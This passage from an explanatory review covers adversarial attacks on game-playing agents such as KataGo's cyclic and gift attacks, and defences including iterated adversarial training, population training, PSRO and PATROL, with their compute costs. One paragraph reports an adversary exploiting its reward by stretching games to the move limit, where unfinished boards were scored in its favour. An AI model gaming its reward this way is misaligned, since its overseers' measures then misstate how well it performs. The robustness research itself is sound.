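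The researchers then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners. These won at least as often as the original adversary had, and they also beat the original runner. They lay flat on the ground and tripped the runner, whereas the original adversary had made it fall without contact. Retraining may therefore have made the runner harder to confuse, which is progress even though it kept losing. Hiding the new adversary from the runner, as in the earlier masking experiment, would show how much of the adversary's success came from physical contact.

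Peng and colleagues saw similar forgetting when they retrained StarCraft II agents against neutral attackers. The agents' success rate under attack rose from 0% to 80%, but without an attack it fell from 95% to 35%.

Testing retrained agents against only the old adversary can make retraining look more effective than it is. Guo and colleagues reported in 2021 that agents retrained against their stronger adversaries became more resistant to attack. However, Czempin and Gleave (2022) point out in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* that Guo and colleagues did not train new adversaries against the retrained agents.

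### KataGo's training on ring positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. KataGo played both sides, so it could learn from the result whether the ring of stones was safe. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other vulnerable ring positions. The aim was to correct the weakness without making KataGo worse at normal Go.

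The old adversary's win rate fell steadily. Against the May 2023 network it lost all 50 test games, even though KataGo used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the updated networks, and it began to win again with a slightly different version of the cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues did the same with two later networks. Each row in the table describes an adversary trained against that row's network or recent versions of it.

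| KataGo network | Further training of the adversary | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with deeper search |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 1,155 GPU-days | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 1,098 GPU-days | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 293 GPU-days | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

The 2024 result followed another round of defence. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the December adversary's games to the training data, and by May that adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. The researchers then trained the May 2023 adversary against the new network, and it learned to make KataGo form a larger, oblong ring.

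The rising win rates don't necessarily mean that KataGo became easier to exploit. The adversary trained against the May 2024 network also won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the 27% won by the adversary trained to beat that network. The December adversary almost always built the same shape inside the ring, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that it had settled on a narrow attack that was hard to improve.

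The newer attack was also easier for a human to copy. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce the December adversary's attack by hand against the December network at 512 visits. With the newer attack's larger ring, he beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

KataGo began releasing stronger networks with a larger design in May 2024. Tseng and colleagues didn't attack these because that would have required changes to their software. Their results therefore don't show whether the networks of 2025 and 2026 still lose to cyclic attacks.

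### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also looked for weaknesses unrelated to rings. They took a version of the original adversary saved before it learned the cyclic attack and trained it against the December 2023 network. The resulting adversary won 91% of its games at 512 visits, where KataGo is already superhuman, by getting KataGo to give away two stones.

This **gift attack** exploits a rule against repeating an earlier whole-board position, which prevents players from capturing and recapturing forever. KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to take one stone back, but the rule forbids it because the capture would recreate an earlier position. The adversary has arranged the surrounding stones so that blocking this recapture saves one of its own dead groups.

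The mistake is strange because KataGo had trained with the rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves the rule forbids. The gift wouldn't have helped KataGo even without the rule.

More search works well against the gift attack, whose win rate falls sharply above 1,024 visits. Pelrine reproduced the attack when KataGo used a single visit but failed at 256 and 512. He suggests that the attack works only if KataGo searches the area enough to favour taking the gift, but not enough to find what follows. The damage always comes a small, fixed number of moves later, whereas a player using the cyclic attack can delay the capture until it is beyond KataGo's search.

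The gift adversary won no games against the original 2022 network, even when that network used only 4 visits. But KataGo's developer found that older networks also misjudged the positions the adversary exploited, so the adversary had probably learned to steer only the December network into them.

The adversary's training also exposed a flaw in its reward. At one stage the adversary dragged out 59% of its training games to the move limit, where the training program scored the unfinished board. It could then win from a position it would have lost if play had continued. Counting these games as losses cut the share to 22%, and penalising them more heavily than any ordinary loss eliminated them.

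### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training after other people had found them. Tseng and colleagues tested whether a defender could do better by searching for attacks in advance. In **iterated adversarial training**, the defender alternates between training a victim and training an adversary against it.

They started with the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. Each round had two stages:

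1. The victim trained on a mixture of games, with 18% against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and 82% against itself. It stopped when its win rate against the adversary levelled off.
2. The adversary trained against a frozen copy of the new victim, which used more search as the adversary improved. This stage ended when the adversary won most games at a chosen search depth or the researchers decided to spend no more computation on it.

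Self-play made up 82% of the games but about 90% of the victim's training data, because the victim learned from both sides' moves in self-play and only from its own in games against the adversary. In preliminary trials, mixtures with 80% or less self-play often made the victim much worse at normal Go, while those with 95% or more slowed its progress against the adversary.

After nine rounds, the victim lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the adversaries it had trained against when it had a moderate amount of search, but it remained vulnerable with very little search. It kept its defences against earlier adversaries, probably because its training data still included games from all previous rounds. It was slightly weaker at normal Go, losing 66% of its games to the 2022 network when both used 4,096 visits, but it was still clearly superhuman.

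The researchers then trained the adversary for a ninth time, without retraining the victim in response. The adversary won 59% of games when the victim used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536, although the adversary had trained only against victims using up to 512.

This adversary had an advantage because it had trained through every earlier round, whereas an outside attacker would normally see only the final victim. To represent such an attacker, the researchers trained the early version of the original adversary against the final victim alone. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. Another adversary, which started from the finished cyclic adversary, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

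Iterated training therefore made the victim considerably harder for a new attacker to beat when the victim searched deeply. But the 42% result shows that the victim still had weaknesses at much greater search depths, so the low win rates at 4,096 visits reflect how hard it was to find an attack that worked there. More training might have found one, as it did for the original cyclic adversary after several hundred GPU-days of little progress.

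In rounds five, six and eight of the nine, the adversaries did badly against the victims they had trained to beat, which made those victims look robust. The final adversary later beat all of these victims, even with 4,096 visits.

All the adversaries in the iterated training, and both new ones, attacked rings. The attacks varied in the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it, but a person who could defend against one version could almost certainly defend against the rest. The victims apparently learned defences that depended on these details, though Tseng and colleagues did not examine the victims' activations to see what rule they had learned.

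The defence carried over to some attacks the victims hadn't trained against. Over the first four rounds, the victims got steadily better at resisting the adversary trained against KataGo's December 2023 network, then stopped improving. The final adversary from the iterated training, which had never trained against the December network, beat it in 36% of games at 4,096 visits.

### What attack and defence cost

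How much compute an attack takes relative to the defence depends on what is counted. Tseng and colleagues put the final victim's total training compute at 28,296 GPU-days. The new adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits took 1,401 GPU-days to train, or 5% of the victim's total. The final adversary from the nine rounds took 7,337 GPU-days, or 26%, including all its earlier training.

Most of the victim's total compute went into training the original KataGo, which the defender would have done anyway. Once an attack existed, defending against it took relatively little compute. Over nine rounds, victim training took 282 GPU-days and adversary training took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Against an attack that never changes, the defender needs far less compute than the attacker.

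A defender who wants to prepare for new attacks needs compute to find them. Training the adversaries took 4,109 GPU-days, excluding the final adversary, which the victim never trained against. The victim's own training brought the total for the nine rounds to 4,391 GPU-days. The outside attacker used about a third of this compute and needed only one weakness, whereas the defender had to correct all of them.

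Tseng and colleagues suggest finding attacks with less compute, so that a defender can train against many more. One proposal, latent adversarial training, disturbs the activations inside the victim's network and trains the network to perform well anyway. The defender then doesn't need to train an opponent that can cause a similar failure through legal moves. Tseng and colleagues did not test this method in Go, where an opponent might be unable to cause some of the disturbances.

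### Training against a population

A victim that trains against one adversary at a time may learn a separate defence to each. Czempin and Gleave instead trained a main agent against a population of *n* opponents, which had the same design and goal but started from different random networks. They alternated between improving the opponents against a fixed main agent and improving the main agent against all the opponents. They hoped that one opponent would resemble whatever adversary an attacker later trained, and that a generally sound policy would be easier to learn than *n* specialised defences.

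Training an agent against a population of opponents has been tested as a defence in two small games. New adversaries were trained against each finished agent, so the attackers could adapt to the defence. In Laser Tag, two players on a grid try to hit each other with a beam. Agents trained by self-play for 25 million steps lost to adversaries trained for fewer than 15 million steps on average, though some agents were much harder to beat than others. Attackers generally needed more steps to beat agents trained against populations of 20 to 80 opponents, and larger populations helped more. The results were noisy, and attackers could still succeed.

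In the other game, Simple Push, a defender knows which of two landmarks is the real target, but its opponent, the aggressor, does not. An aggressor trained by self-play was easy to exploit, probably because it had to work out the target by watching the defender, which could mislead it. When the aggressor was instead trained against a population of opponents, new adversaries did no better against it than ordinary self-play opponents had done against the original aggressor. A population of two was enough, and adding more opponents made no significant difference.

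In Simple Push, the original attack worked only after the researchers added a channel that let the players send each other one of 50 symbols. The symbols didn't change the rules of movement or scoring, and the players' bodies were the same in both versions. This supports the idea that an adversary benefits from controlling more of the victim's inputs.

Population training takes a lot of compute because every opponent trains for as long as the main agent. With 80 opponents, a 25-million-step agent requires just over 2 billion steps in total, 81 times as many as self-play. An attacker who needed the full 50 million steps that the researchers allowed would still use less than 3% of that total. Population training can therefore force an attacker to train for longer, while reducing the attacker's compute as a fraction of the defender's.

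Czempin and Gleave also describe ARC, an earlier defence for driving agents trained by imitation. It trains the agent further against several adversarial cars at once and discourages it from moving too far from its original policy, so that it still drives well in ordinary traffic. When ARC's developers tested the original agents' vulnerability, they included adversaries that could cause only preventable collisions. This restriction helps because even a perfect driver can't avoid every crash.

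### Searching for an equilibrium

**Policy-space response oracles** (PSRO) is a training method that chooses opponents more systematically. It keeps a growing list of policies for each player and finds the equilibrium of a smaller game in which players may choose only from these lists. It then trains a new policy to do as well as possible against the opponent's equilibrium mixture, adds that policy to the list and repeats the process.

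In rock-paper-scissors, if PSRO's list of policies starts with only rock, the best response is paper. With rock and paper on the list, the equilibrium is to play paper every time, so the next response is scissors. With all three on the list, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no new policy can beat it on average. PSRO avoids the cycling of simple self-play because it keeps the old policies.

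Go has far too many strategies to list, and each new response requires a training run. If every response took as much compute as the original cyclic adversary, training ten of them would take about as much as training the 2022 KataGo network. PSRO might discover the cyclic attack without human help, but not necessarily early.

Another method, regularized equilibrium learning, doesn't need a list. During training, it penalizes each player for moving away from a reference policy. The penalty dampens the cycling so that the players' policies can converge, and the converged policies become the new reference. DeepMind used this method in DeepNash, which plays Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the identities of each other's pieces. Stratego has about 10¹⁷⁵ times as many possible courses of play as Go, so the size of Go alone doesn't rule the method out. Tseng and colleagues recommend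 both PSRO and DeepNash's method for future work on Go, but they tested neither against a newly trained adversary.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATROL*, developed a training method for two-player zero-sum games with a mathematical guarantee. They first show why an equilibrium policy is robust. Let V(π₁, π₂) be the first player's expected return, and let π₁\* and π₂\* be a pair of equilibrium policies. Then for any other policies π₁ and π₂,

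V(π₁, π₂\*) ≤ V(π₁\*, π₂\*) ≤ V(π₁\*, π₂)

The right-hand inequality means that a player using π₁\* can expect at least its equilibrium return, whatever the opponent does. The left-hand inequality means that no other policy can guarantee more.

Guo and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a victim and an adversary against each other may never reach an equilibrium, even in simple games. Their method, PATROL, instead searches for the equilibrium directly and provably converges to it in the limit.

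The guarantee holds fully only in the limit, but real training stops after a finite number of steps, so experiments are needed to measure how much an opponent could still gain from the resulting policy. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, which included simulated robots and StarCraft II, PATROL's policies resisted existing attacks significantly better than policies from self-play. Liu and colleagues have also proposed a provable defence against attackers who may have only partial control of the opponent.

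Peng and colleagues independently tested PATROL in their StarCraft game with one marine on each side. The defended agent succeeded in 98% of games without an attack and 82% with the neutral attacker present, compared with 4% for an undefended agent under the same attack. Its success rate fell to 38% after the researchers changed the number of attackers and retrained them.

The proof covers two players with opposing rewards, not a third party whose numbers can change, so this result doesn't contradict it. But the protection did weaken against an attacker who adapted in a way the guarantee didn't cover. Peng and colleagues also point out that the 82% result assumed the defender knew about the attacking agent in advance.

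### Victims that keep learning

In all these tests, the victim is frozen after training, so the attacker can practise against the same policy for as long as necessary. Tseng and colleagues suggest letting the victim learn while an attacker is still developing an exploit. Guo and colleagues similarly allow the defender, after many losses, to collect games and retrain the victim.

The compute used in the nine rounds suggests that such updates could be fast. The victims needed between 8 and 85 GPU-days to learn to resist each new adversary, while the adversaries needed between 238 and 1,195 to recover, and several recovered only partly. A defender who could collect enough losing games might therefore respond much faster than the attacker could find the next weakness.

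However, those victims had unlimited games against each adversary. A deployed agent may see only a few attacks before it suffers serious harm, and its operator has to recognize them among ordinary losses. An attacker who has downloaded the agent can also practise privately against a frozen copy, which gives the deployed version no chance to adapt before the finished attack is used.

A hurried update can also badly damage an agent's normal performance, as the retrained runner and StarCraft agents show. Developers avoid this risk by freezing a tested agent. With updates, an operator would have to test each new version on ordinary tasks and against newly trained adversaries before releasing it, which would reduce the defender's speed advantage.
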